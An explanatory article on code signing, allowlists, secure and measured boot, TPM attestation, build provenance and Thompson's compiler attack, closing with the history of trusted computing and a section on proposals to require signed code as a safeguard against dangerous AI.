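# Computers that run only approved code: signed executables as a safeguard against dangerous AI

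## What would it mean for a computer to run only approved code?

Code signing means attaching a digital signature to a program so that a computer can check where the program came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Most personal computers warn the user about an unsigned program, or limit what it can reach, but run it anyway if the user insists. A computer that runs only approved code will not start a program without a signature from a party the machine accepts. Many phones and game consoles work roughly this way. Computer companies once proposed something similar for the personal computer, and some people worried about dangerous AI now propose it as a safeguard.

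### One program, from its author to a user

Suppose a developer, Ana, writes a program that renames photographs by the date they were taken. She writes it as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A compiler translates that text into an executable, a file of instructions that a processor can run. Most users receive only the executable. They cannot read it, so a copy with a few malicious instructions added would look much the same to them.

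Ana starts by computing a hash of the file. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the rules for federal computer systems, specifies several such functions in *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) for detecting whether a message has changed. Their hashes are 160 to 512 bits long. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one, but NIST calls it computationally infeasible to find two that do, or to construct a file that matches a given hash. If someone alters a single instruction in Ana's program, the hash almost certainly changes.

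A hash alone gives the user little protection, because an intruder who replaces the file on Ana's download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. Ana needs to attach a value that only she could have made, so she generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. In the scheme that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes, only the holder of the private key can generate a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. The signer usually signs the hash, which is much shorter than the file.

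The arithmetic behind RSA, one of the approved methods, fits in a few lines if the numbers are absurdly small. Let Ana's public key be the pair 33 and 3, and her private key the number 7. Say the hash of her program is 4. To sign, she raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

Her signature is 16. The user's machine raises it to the public power, 3, and again keeps the remainder:

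16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The result is 4, which matches the hash that the machine computed from the downloaded file. An altered program would have a different hash, say 9, and the comparison would fail. Only someone who has the secret number, 7, can make a signature that comes out as 9. With numbers this small, anybody could work out the 7 from the factors of 33. Real keys use a number of more than six hundred digits, whose factors nobody knows how to find in any reasonable time with today's computers. Real schemes also add padding to block shortcuts that would work against the toy version.

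So far the user's machine can establish that the holder of a certain private key signed the file, but not that the holder is Ana. To provide that link, Ana sends her public key to a certification authority, an organisation that confirms her identity and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key is hers. The authority's signature needs checking too, and the chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, which is a public key, usually an authority's, already stored on the user's machine. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, advise against making these anchors permanent. If a thief obtained the private key matching a permanent anchor, nobody could stop the machine from accepting the thief's signatures.

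When a user downloads the photo program, the operating system computes its hash, checks Ana's signature with the public key in her certificate, and checks the certificate against a trust anchor. It should also check the certificate's dates and whether the authority has revoked it (withdrawn it early). Some systems add a time stamp from an independent service, so that a signature Ana made while her certificate was valid still counts after the certificate expires. These checks are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the software that performs them, so stricter machines begin checking at start-up, and some can report to other parties what they have loaded.

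Even if Ana publishes her source code for anyone to inspect, her signature doesn't show that the executable came from that source. Provenance can show this, because it is a verifiable record of who made a program, from what source and by what process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that the software industry maintains, compares it to a factory stamp, since the system that builds the executable marks the file with a record of where and how it was built. The specification gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, where an attacker published software that did not come from the sources it claimed. A build server that followed the specification would have recorded the actual sources, and users could have noticed the mismatch. Provenance also lets outsiders rebuild the program.

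### Refusing the known bad, or admitting the known good

Antivirus software blocks programs on a list of known threats and lets everything else run. An allowlist does the reverse, letting the machine run only the programs on the list. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* ("whitelist" is the older word for allowlist), judge that allowlists can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against previously unseen malicious programs. Attackers increasingly tailor such programs to one victim, so no list of known threats will contain them. An allowlist can block them without recognising them because they haven't been approved.

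The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the list, and what it contains matters a good deal. Suppose many people in an office use Ana's program, and the administrator lists its hash. That entry approves exactly one file, whatever its name or location on the disk. When Ana fixes a bug, the corrected version has a different hash, and no machine in the office will run it until the administrator adds the new one. If the administrator forgets to remove the old entry, the faulty version can still run.

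The administrator could instead list Ana as a publisher and accept anything with her valid signature. Her updates would then run immediately, but so would every other program she has signed, including old versions with known security holes. Sedgewick and colleagues say that combining signatures with hashes generally gives the most accurate control, but warn that the upkeep can be a significant burden. Many products reduce that work by using trusted updaters, programs whose additions go onto the list automatically, though part of the decision about what may run then depends on those programs.

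Allowlists work well on computers that need few programs, such as the guide's example of a public kiosk that needs only a web browser and some security software. The guide strongly recommends them for high-risk machines, where security matters more than unrestricted use, and says they are more practical where a central administrator manages many similar machines. It says they are generally not feasible for home and small-office computers, which lack central management. A household could leave the list to the company that made its computer, but that company would then decide what the household can run.

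### Origin and safety

People who call a program "signed" or "verified" may mean any of four things: that the file is unaltered, that its maker is known, that an approver (the party whose signature the machine requires) accepted it, or that it is safe to run.

A valid signature shows that code has not changed since it was signed, as long as the mathematics holds and the private key has stayed secret. It also identifies who controlled the signing key, but that party may have received the code from someone else, so provenance gives a fuller account of where the code came from. Whether a signature shows approval depends on whose it is. Cooper and colleagues describe two common arrangements. In an app store, developers submit their programs, the store vets them under its own policy, and the store's key signs those that pass. With independently distributed software, the developer signs with her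 own certified key and the maker of the operating system does not vet the program, so the user may have to decide whether to trust her. Both signatures are valid, but only the store's shows that someone other than the developer vetted the program.

| | Ana signs with her own certified key | An app store vets and signs | An office lists the file's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file unaltered? | Yes, since Ana signed it | Yes, since the store signed it | Yes, since the office listed it |
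| Who made it? | Someone with Ana's key; the authority confirmed her identity | The store verified the developer's identity | The hash alone gives no answer |
| Did an approver accept it? | Only if the machine treats Ana as one | Yes, the store | Yes, the office |
| Is it safe to run? | No answer | As far as the store's vetting goes | As far as the office's testing goes |

No column has a plain yes in the bottom row. Ana could put instructions in her photo program that copy the pictures to a stranger, sign it, and send it out with valid provenance, and every check would pass. SLSA's list of threats includes a case of this kind, SpySheriff, which its producer offered as protection against spyware but which was itself malicious. Where the source code is open, provenance at least ensures that the harmful instructions are somewhere people might find them. For closed software, SLSA acknowledges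 that it has no solution to a malicious producer and says that users must have some other basis for trusting the organisation. Honest producers also make mistakes, and signing a file does not remove them.

Safety can't be established in the same way, because the first three questions concern the file's past, which someone can record and sign, whereas safety concerns what the program will do in future, on inputs nobody has tried. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running, and the same limit applies to nearly every other question about what programs do. Reviewers can still examine a particular program and often reach a sound verdict, but that verdict is a judgement. The signature doesn't make the judgement any better and only shows that the file on the user's machine is the one they reviewed.

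Safety also depends on who is using the program. A disk-erasing tool that technicians use routinely would be disastrous if an intruder ran it, and its hash is the same in both cases.

### What the owner gives up

A general-purpose computer can run any program its owner supplies. The idea goes back to the same work by Turing, which described a single machine that could do the work of any other machine if given a description of it. Practical computers achieve this by storing instructions in memory in the same form as data. The owner can turn a computer from a typewriter into a photo album by loading a different file, without rewiring anything. This is why Ana could invent a program that the machine's makers had never thought of and try it a minute after writing it.

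She could not do this on a machine that runs only approved code. Each time she changed a line and recompiled, she would have a new file with a new hash and no approval. She would need a signature for every draft, a special developer mode, or a second computer without the restriction. The processor might be identical to the one in her old machine and capable of the same computations, but she would no longer decide which of them it performs.

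The effect of the check therefore depends on who controls the trust anchors. If Ana can install her own public key on her own machine, the check protects her from other people's programs without limiting what she can run. Companies that sign their internal software already do this. If only the manufacturer or a regulator can change the keys, her machine is closer to a games console than to a personal computer. A check meant to protect other people from what the owner might run can't leave the keys with the owner.

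### Why this interests people worried about AI

An AI system is software, so however capable it is, it can't run on a machine that won't execute its code. The essay *Keep the Future Human* says that the most capable systems need specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. These chips can include security features like those that restrict most modern phones to approved operating system software. A forum post, *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, suggests that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, could themselves block a model from loading. Another post, *Share AI safety ideas*, proposes putting updatable lists of bad models in chips and operating systems, much as antivirus software uses lists of known malware, with lists of permitted models as a fallback if the bad ones become too numerous to track.

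Signed executables might fail as a safeguard for two reasons. First, the check might miss dangerous AI. It examines executables, but an AI model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are learned numbers that an approved program can read in as ordinary data. A signature also shows only where code came from, and the worry is about what the system will do. Second, the change might come too late. The general-purpose computers already in homes, offices and data centres run what their owners give them. Somebody would have to design replacements, persuade or oblige people to use them, and decide who holds the signing keys before AI can do most skilled research work, or cause catastrophic harm, without human direction.

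## How does a machine check a program before running it?

The operating system that checks Ana's signature is itself a program, so an intruder could defeat the check without touching her file by replacing the operating system with a version that accepts everything. To prevent this, an earlier piece of software has to check the operating system, and something earlier still has to check that software. Nothing checks the first code in the sequence, so designers try to make it small and impossible to alter. Engineers call this sequence, in which each piece of software checks the next before handing over control, a chain of trust.

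### From the power button to the first program

The iPhone starts up through a short, strict chain of checks. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor first runs code that was written into read-only memory when the chip was made. Nobody can change this code, and the phone runs it without checking it. The code contains Apple's public key, which it uses to verify the signature on the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and decides which other programs may run. If one of these early stages fails to load or verify, the phone stops in a repair mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore its factory settings.

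A personal computer has parts and software from many companies, so one company's key is not enough. Most PCs follow a standard called UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) for their firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware and looks for an operating system. The standard's checking procedure, Secure Boot, compares a program with two lists, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). The firmware first checks a deny list and refuses the program if it finds a match. It then checks an allow list and refuses the program if it finds no match. Each list can hold hashes of particular files and certificates of particular signers. Under the UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, a program may carry several signatures and needs only one match on the allow list, but a single match on the deny list blocks it.

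Two further kinds of key protect the lists but are not used to approve programs. A key exchange key can authorise changes to either list, and each machine's single platform key can authorise changes to the key exchange keys. The PC's maker and Microsoft normally supply the initial keys and lists, though the owner can usually replace them.

When the firmware rejects a program, a PC tends to continue starting up, whereas an iPhone would stop. The PC's firmware skips the program, records the rejection in a table that the operating system can read later, and tries the next item on its startup list. The NSA points out that if the firmware rejects the software for one storage controller, the machine can still start from a different drive. A Mac starts a recovery system after a signature error, but Apple also offers a security setting for people who build and sign their own kernels.

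Secure Boot on a PC leaves some code unchecked. According to the guide *UEFI Secure Boot*, the standard assumes that the manufacturer's own firmware is trustworthy, so checking begins with other companies' code. Some processors do check the firmware against a key value burned into the chip. According to the NSA, a PC in a fast start-up mode may also skip checking components that it uses often or that haven't changed.

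The larger gap comes after the kernel has started. Some kernels also check drivers, but an ordinary PC with Secure Boot switched on will still run Ana's unsigned photo program, because its kernel isn't configured to block it. To restrict every program, the kernel has to check each one as it loads.

Linux can use its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) to check a program before running it. According to the IMA documentation, *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the kernel computes the hash of a file, reads the signature stored with it, and verifies that signature with a key from its list of public keys. If the check fails, the user sees "Permission denied". The kernel adds a key to that list only if a key it already trusts has signed the new one, so the check on Ana's program depends on the keys that the machine accepted at start-up.

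IMA can also compare a file with a stored, unsigned hash, which it updates whenever a program writes to the file. A match then doesn't show that anyone approved the new contents, so an approver would have to require signatures. Even then, the check doesn't cover the file's name, so a signed program that moves files would still pass if someone gave it the name of the program that deletes them.

### Recording instead of refusing

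Secure boot requires a decision in advance about what may run, whereas measured boot lets everything run and keeps a record that later software cannot falsify. The record is stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate chip or a protected mode of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) states that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately.

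Before each piece of start-up software hands over control, it computes the hash of the next component and sends it to the TPM. The TPM keeps these hashes in special registers, and no command can set such a register to a value of the sender's choosing. Software can only extend it, by a rule that Microsoft gives in *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices*:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next component)

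In a toy version, every hash is a two-digit number, and the hash function writes two such numbers side by side and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The firmware's hash is 12, the boot loader's is 35 and the kernel's is 58. An intruder then alters the firmware, changing its hash to 13, and leaves the other two components alone.

| Component the machine records | Register with the original firmware | Register with the altered firmware |
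|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12 or 13) | 0012 → 12 | 0013 → 13 |
| Boot loader (35) | 1235 → 71 | 1335 → 74 |
| Kernel (58) | 7158 → 77 | 7458 → 86 |

The final values differ even though the boot loader and kernel are the same in both columns, because each value of the register is used to calculate the next. The final value also depends on the order in which the programs are recorded. With the original firmware, recording the kernel before the boot loader would give 26.

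With numbers this small, the altered firmware could hide the change by sending one extra value, 13. That would turn 86 back into 77, since 8613 leaves a remainder of 77. With a 256-bit hash, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a value. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement once the TPM has it, because the update runs only one way. Software also cannot clear the first 16 registers, which Microsoft notes return to their starting values only when the TPM itself resets.

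One register can combine any number of measurements, but nobody can recover the individual components from the value 77. The machine therefore keeps a log that lists each component and its hash. An auditor repeats the arithmetic from the log and compares the result with the register. If the two match, nobody has edited the log. On Linux, IMA continues the record after start-up. It begins with a combined hash of the start-up registers, then adds the hash of each further file its policy covers.

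Measured boot works only if the first measurement is accurate. If the altered firmware measured itself, it could report 12 instead of 13 and the final value would look right. Code that runs earlier therefore has to measure the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group calls this code a root of trust, meaning a part whose misbehaviour nobody could detect. Secure boot depends on the same kind of part.

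A machine can use either method without the other. The NSA warns that administrators sometimes see a TPM at work and assume that Secure Boot is on, when the machine may be recording all the code it loads without blocking any of it.

### Reporting to someone at a distance

Ana's employer wants to know which kernel her laptop is running before letting it onto the office network. Through attestation, the laptop can send its record to the employer in a form the employer can check. The employer's server first sends the laptop a random number. The TPM signs the number together with its register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip, and the laptop returns this signed report, called a quote, along with the log. The server verifies the signature, replays the log, and compares each hash with those it expects. The random number shows that the report is new, so a laptop that has been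 altered since yesterday can't reuse yesterday's report.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles in such an exchange. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on that judgement. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party, or the employer could leave the judging to a specialist firm.

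Ana could try to write software that imitates a TPM and signs whatever she likes. To rule this out, the TPM's manufacturer issues a certificate for a key inside each genuine device, and the maker of the computer can issue another to show that the TPM is properly attached to that machine. The key that signs reports can sign only hashes that the TPM has computed. Every genuine report begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM does not allow this key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker, so nobody can use it to sign a forged report.

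These certificates threaten privacy because a unique key could let companies link everything a person does on one machine. The Trusted Computing Group proposes an intermediary that confirms a signing key belongs to a genuine TPM without revealing which one.

The verifier still needs an allowlist, which can identify acceptable software by hash or by signer. The Trusted Computing Group says that machines often need to record both, so that a verifier can reject one withdrawn version without rejecting everything from the same company.

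Attestation is more effective when the relying party has something the machine needs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that puts an encrypted machine-learning model on its customers' devices. The manufacturer's server releases the decryption key only after a device attests that it is running the right protected software. The purpose in this example is to keep the model secret, possibly from the customer as well.

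Sealed storage applies the same condition inside a single machine. Microsoft explains in *TPM fundamentals* that the TPM can lock a key to particular register values and will unlock it only when the registers hold those values again. Microsoft's BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk, uses this feature. Suppose the TPM has sealed the disk key to the value 77 from the toy example. The laptop still starts with the altered firmware, but the register holds 86, so the TPM withholds the key. The intruder's software can run, but it can't read the files on the disk.

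The TPM cannot distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones. A legitimate firmware update also alters the registers and can lock owners out of their own disks. Switching the registers to a different hash function has the same effect, so Microsoft advises owners to suspend BitLocker first or have a recovery key ready.

### After the program has started

A check made when a file is opened covers the file's contents only at that moment. The IMA documentation lists later changes to memory as outside IMA's scope. It also says that the kernel logs a violation if a program has a file open for writing while the kernel is measuring it, because the contents may change after the measurement.

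Operating systems usually load a large program in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and fetch each page from the disk when the program first needs it. A single check at launch could therefore miss a page that someone replaces on the disk afterward. To prevent this, Apple's systems store a hash of every page in a list that the developer signs. Whenever the kernel fetches a page of code, it computes the page's hash and compares it with the one in the list. If the two differ, the kernel withholds the page and the program normally crashes. Linux offers similar protection for single files (fs-verity) and for whole read-only disk volumes (dm-verity).

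An attacker may also, without changing anything on disk, feed a running program input that contains malicious instructions. If a bug lets the attacker direct the processor to that input, the machine runs unchecked code. The usual defence is a rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable but never both at once. The program's verified instructions are in executable pages and so can't be overwritten, while its data is in writable pages, which the processor won't run. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, adopted this rule in 2003.

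Some legitimate programs have to break this rule. A web browser speeds up the JavaScript on a web page by translating it into processor instructions as the page runs, so no one could have signed those instructions beforehand. A machine that strictly enforces the rule must either make an exception for the browser or run web pages more slowly. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker from making a faulty program run its own approved instructions in a harmful order.

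### Would checking every launch be too slow?

One practical objection is that a computer starts programs constantly and can't afford to verify each one. The cost has two parts, hashing the file and verifying a signature on the hash. Wei Dai's 2009 benchmarks for Crypto++, a library of cryptographic software, give speeds for both on a 1.83 GHz Intel Core 2 processor, which was ordinary at the time. It hashed about 111 megabytes a second with SHA-256 and took 0.16 milliseconds to verify a signature with a 2,048-bit RSA key. For a program of 100 megabytes:

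hashing: 100 MB ÷ 111 MB per second ≈ 0.9 seconds

verifying the signature: 0.00016 seconds

Checking the signature takes almost no time, but hashing the program would delay every launch by nearly a second, which users would notice. Many recent processors have special instructions for SHA-256 and can hash a gigabyte or more per second on one core, which cuts the delay to a tenth of a second or less.

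Checking a program page by page removes most of the delay at launch. A program of 100 megabytes has about 24,400 pages, so at 32 bytes per hash, the signed list of hashes takes up roughly 0.78 megabytes. Only this list needs checking at launch, which would take the 2009 processor about 7 milliseconds. Each page then takes another 37 microseconds to check when the program first uses it, and the program may never use many of its pages. A kernel can also record that a file has passed and skip the check until the file changes.

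So the objection fails for ordinary programs on ordinary computers. It is stronger for very small devices and at start-up, when the machine must check many components before the user can do anything. This start-up delay is why some PCs have the fast modes that skip part of the work.

### Tracing a program back to its source code

Every check so far starts from the finished executable. A provenance record ties that executable to its source code, but only if readers have reason to believe the record, so SLSA grades these records by how hard they are to forge. At the lowest build level, a record only has to exist, and Ana could write it herself. At the second, a hosted build service has to generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build instructions Ana supplies, so that she can't forge the record.

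Software usually passes through several people and machines before it reaches a user. A colleague may review Ana's source code, a server compiles it, and another server packages the result. In-toto, a framework that Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, covers all of these steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A user's machine can then detect whether someone changed the source code between review and compilation by checking that its hash stayed the same.

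These records still depend on a trustworthy build server. An intruder who controls it can compile malicious code and sign a record that names the legitimate source. Other people can check for this by repeating the build, but a different result doesn't ordinarily prove tampering, because compilers often put the time of day, folder names or the order of files into their output. Projects that practise reproducible builds remove these differences, so anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical executable with an identical hash. An approver could then require matching results from several organisations that don't share a server. For closed software, only people with access to the source code can take part.

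Someone who steals Ana's key could still sign a malicious version and send it to a single victim, and neither Ana nor anyone rebuilding her public releases would see it. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that anyone can add to, but nobody can remove entries without being noticed. Users' machines refuse to run any program whose hash or signature isn't in the log, so the malicious version will run only if the thief adds it to the log, where Ana can find it.

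A machine can check that a program is in the log without downloading the whole list. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log. To show that Ana's program is in the log, the operator sends the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user's machine recomputes the root. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper specified a log of this kind for website certificates in 2013, and the Sigstore project runs one for software. The operator does not judge the entries, so the log protects users only if people like Ana look for entries under their names that they didn't make.

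### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way around source inspection in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument relies on the fact that a compiler is itself a program, and that programmers usually compile each new version of it with the previous one.

Suppose someone changes a compiler so that it adds a hidden way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would spot the change, so the culprit adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The culprit compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code. The source is now clean, but the executable will insert the changes into every later version of the compiler that anyone compiles with it. Thompson concluded that no amount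 of inspecting source code protects a person who relies on tools that somebody else made.

The argument applies to most of the safeguards above. Ana's source code would contain nothing malicious, and her build record would be accurate. Her program would also be reproducible, because everyone who rebuilt it with the same compiler would get the same tainted file.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a reply called diverse double-compiling, which tests a suspect compiler, S, using a second compiler, T, from an independent origin. The tester first uses T to compile the published source code of S. The result, X, will not match S byte for byte, because T translates programs differently, but it should behave as the source code prescribes. The tester then uses X to compile the same source code again, producing Y. If no one has tampered with S, X and S translate programs in the same way, so Y should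 be identical to S. If Y differs, someone has tampered with S or the tester has overlooked some variation in the build.

The comparison works only if S was built from its published source in a known way and the compiler gives the same output each time, so it depends on reproducible builds. T can have flaws, and even contain malicious code, as long as it has no hidden changes that would affect how it compiles the source code of S and so produce a false match. In his later doctoral dissertation, Wheeler formally proved the method and applied it to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

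Wheeler's test can therefore show that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code, which had looked hopeless after Thompson's argument. This makes the source worth reading again, though somebody still has to read it and recognise anything harmful.

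## What happened when this was proposed for personal computers?

Computer scientists first wanted machines that check every program because of viruses. Viruses in the 1980s spread by copying themselves into other executables, so checking whether a file had changed could reveal an infection. At first the aim was to protect computer owners from other people's programs. By the mid-1990s some companies also wanted to protect their films, music and payment systems from the owners, and most of the opposition dates from then.

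### Signatures against viruses

In 1987 Maria Pozzo and Terence Gray, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed that a computer should check whether an executable has changed since installation each time it starts. They considered ordinary file permissions inadequate because they only stop unauthorised users from altering programs. A virus runs with the permissions of whoever started the infected program, so it can alter anything that person can.

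Pozzo and Gray also tried grading programs by origin, on the LOCUS operating system. Each program had a credibility rating and each user had a risk level, and the system started only programs rated at or above the user's risk level. Users could still choose to run a less credible program by typing a separate command, "run-untrusted", so the restriction was in effect a warning.

George Davida, Yvo Desmedt and Brian Matt extended the check to software distribution in 1989. In their scheme, a trusted device called the authenticator checks who produced a program and whether it has been altered, and a similar device in each user's machine checks the program again when it runs. They relied on the producer to supply software without viruses.

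Neither scheme became standard on ordinary PCs, and people bought antivirus scanners instead. Most of these machines ran MS-DOS, which gave every program full access to the computer, so a virus could have altered the checking software too.

In 1994 Bellcore, the research company of the US regional telephone companies, announced Betsi, a free service that would confirm who had produced a program and then sign it. One reader of a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts wrote that many of the Mac viruses he had seen came from Microsoft on new, sealed disks, and that a signature wouldn't have raised his confidence. Another replied in the thread *Announcing Bellcore's Trusted Software Integrity (Betsi) System* (1994) that Microsoft could sign its own disks, so a third party that didn't test the software added nothing.

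Intertrust, which developed technology for selling digital content, wanted the approver to test programs before signing them. Its patent *Systems and methods for using cryptography to protect secure computing environments*, from a family first filed in August 1996, describes the procedure. Each program comes with a specification of what it does. A "verifying authority" analyses and tests the program, compares the results with the specification, and signs the program if the two agree. The authority may refuse a harmful program even if its specification is accurate. Protected machines run only programs signed by an authority they accept. Several authorities can sign the same program, so a bank or a government could insist on a signature from one it trusts.

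The inventors treated the machine's owner as a possible attacker. An owner might want to switch off a payment mechanism, copy something without permission, or redirect a payment to herself. The inventors observed that most security designs assume users have no reason to compromise their own machines, and they thought this assumption was seriously flawed for electronic commerce. The patents did not lead to a general scheme for approving PC programs, but they were valuable. Intertrust sued Microsoft for infringement in 2001, and Microsoft paid $440 million to settle in 2004.

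### An industry alliance and a bill in the Senate

Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999 to write a common security standard. The first version, published in July 2001, described the chip now called the TPM.

In *Trusted Computing*, a master's thesis on the controversy, James Hinde (2004) compared two early papers in which the Alliance explained the chip's purpose. The only business example in both was a server that checks a PC's software before letting the PC download proprietary data. The Alliance also wrote that its process made no value judgements about the software it measured. Hinde considered this neutrality specious, because a film company could accept only its business partner's media player and reject a rival player exactly as it would reject a malicious program, and the Alliance could deny any responsibility.

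In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have made it a federal crime to sell a digital device without security technology that carried out copyright owners' instructions. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Hollings argued that few people would pay $50 a month for faster email, but more would want broadband if they could get films over it. He said the studios would not release films online until they had some assurance against copying.

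The bill did not say that computers must refuse unsigned programs, but a general-purpose computer probably could not have complied without doing so, because its owner could have loaded a media player that ignored the copyright owner's instructions. Eight days after Hollings introduced the bill, the heads of the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, wrote to him in protest. They said that it would not stop piracy and would damage many legitimate uses of computers, and that entertainment was a relatively minor use of the technology. The bill never got out of committee.

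### Palladium

Microsoft's own plan became public three months later, when *Newsweek* reported on a project called Palladium. Bill Gates told the magazine that the company had first thought about music but found email and documents far more interesting. One example was an email that the recipient could not print, forward, or open after a set time. Hinde thinks such uses partly explain the fierce reaction. Copy protection on films had at most irritated many people, and now they could imagine it applying to messages from their colleagues.

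Microsoft presented Palladium as a security measure and said it would be part of a future version of Windows. Intel announced supporting hardware, LaGrande, in September 2002. David Reed, a computer scientist who posted as DPR, described it as a vault that would keep protected content away from unauthorised code even on "your" own computer. In *Intel* (DPR, 2002), he compared it to the Intel 432, an ambitious processor of the early 1980s that sold badly. Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003, and the Trusted Computing Group succeeded the Alliance in April.

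Microsoft denied that a Palladium PC would run only software the company had approved, though many people believed it would. The design supports the denial. A small separate kernel, the nexus, would have run alongside Windows and managed programs written for it. The security chip had no part in starting the operating system or deciding whether an ordinary program could load, so it could not have blocked either.

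Seth Schoen, in *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), divided the design into four features:

- **Memory curtaining.** The hardware prevents programs from reading or altering each other's memory. Even the operating system has no access to the curtained areas, so an intruder who takes over the operating system can't get in either.
- **Secure input and output.** Keystrokes travel to a program, and its output travels to the screen, by a route that other software cannot watch.
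- **Sealed storage.** The key to a file is tied to the program that locked it as well as to the computer. If a virus emails someone's diary to strangers, they can't read it.
- **Remote attestation.** The computer reports its software to another party.

None of these features requires a computer to reject a program. Schoen argued that if programs can't interfere with one another, there is no security reason to ban any of them. A ban would also need a way to recognise bad software, which he called a daunting task. He noted that some proprietary systems treat all unsigned software as bad, but expected PC users to reject that approach.

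Palladium would have refused access to data, however, and its reports would have let other people refuse service.

| What the user does | Does the program run? | What can go wrong for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts Ana's unsigned photo program | Yes | Nothing |
| Starts Linux instead of Windows | Yes | Files sealed under Windows stay locked |
| Opens a sealed file with a rival program | Yes, but it can't get the key | The file is unreadable |
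| Visits a website that demands an approved browser, using another one | Yes | The website can turn the user away |

Hinde points out that people had long used software to check whether programs had changed, but the computer's owner decided which programs were authorised. With attestation, whoever held the rights to the data the owner wanted would make that decision. Microsoft's answers were about what the machine would do, but critics worried mostly about how companies would treat people who ran unapproved software.

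### Anderson and the price of leaving

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote a widely cited FAQ about trusted computing. His main objection was economic. He drew on work by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian to argue that a software company's value depends largely on what it would cost its customers to switch to a competitor.

Suppose that a firm with 100 employees pays $500 per person for office software, and that a free rival is just as good. Retraining the staff and converting the old files would cost $400 per person. The firm would save money by leaving:

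100 × ($500 − $400) = $10,000

The seller must therefore drop its price to about $400 to keep the firm. Now suppose the seller's program has sealed every document the firm has written, so that the rival can't open them. If switching then costs $1,500 per person because the firm must recreate its documents, the seller can charge nearly that much and still keep the firm. The figures are invented, but the argument holds whenever sealing raises the cost of switching.

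Anderson also thought attestation would hurt open-source software, which anyone may modify. A certified program would lose its certification as soon as a programmer improved it, and few individual programmers could afford to have each new version certified.

Microsoft replied that users would decide which programs ran under the nexus. Hinde found this plausible only if one ignored Microsoft's market share. Most people had to exchange Word and Excel files, so the freedom to run a competing program would be of little use if those files opened only in Microsoft's programs. Schoen noted that IBM researchers had already published free software that let Linux use the chip, so the hardware was not limited to Windows. But a bank could still have rejected customers who used Linux.

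There was evidence that companies would use such a power. Schoen describes how MSN, Microsoft's internet service, briefly refused to serve web pages to competitors' browsers. Users got around the restriction by setting their browsers to identify as Microsoft's, and customers of banks that insisted on Microsoft's browser did the same. Attestation would have prevented this workaround, because the chip would have signed only an accurate report.

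### Stallman, Green and the document list

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" because the computer would obey someone other than its owner. He imagined an employee whose boss emails her an order to do something illegal. She forwards the email to a reporter, but the reporter's computer will not open it. He also warned that companies or governments could send out new rules at any time and make existing documents unreadable, even to the people who wrote them.

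That second fear came from Lucky Green, a cryptography activist, who inferred it in June 2002 from one detail in *Newsweek*. The magazine had said that Palladium would allow documents that people could read only for a week. Green reasoned that this would require a clock the user could not reset, probably one on an internet server, so programs would have to contact a server regularly. During that contact, the software's maker could have the program download a list of unlicensed copies whose documents no other copy should open. The maker could just as easily include a list of individual documents that someone had banned, which Green called a document revocation list. Anderson repeated the idea and claimed that it had apparently been part of the plan from the start.

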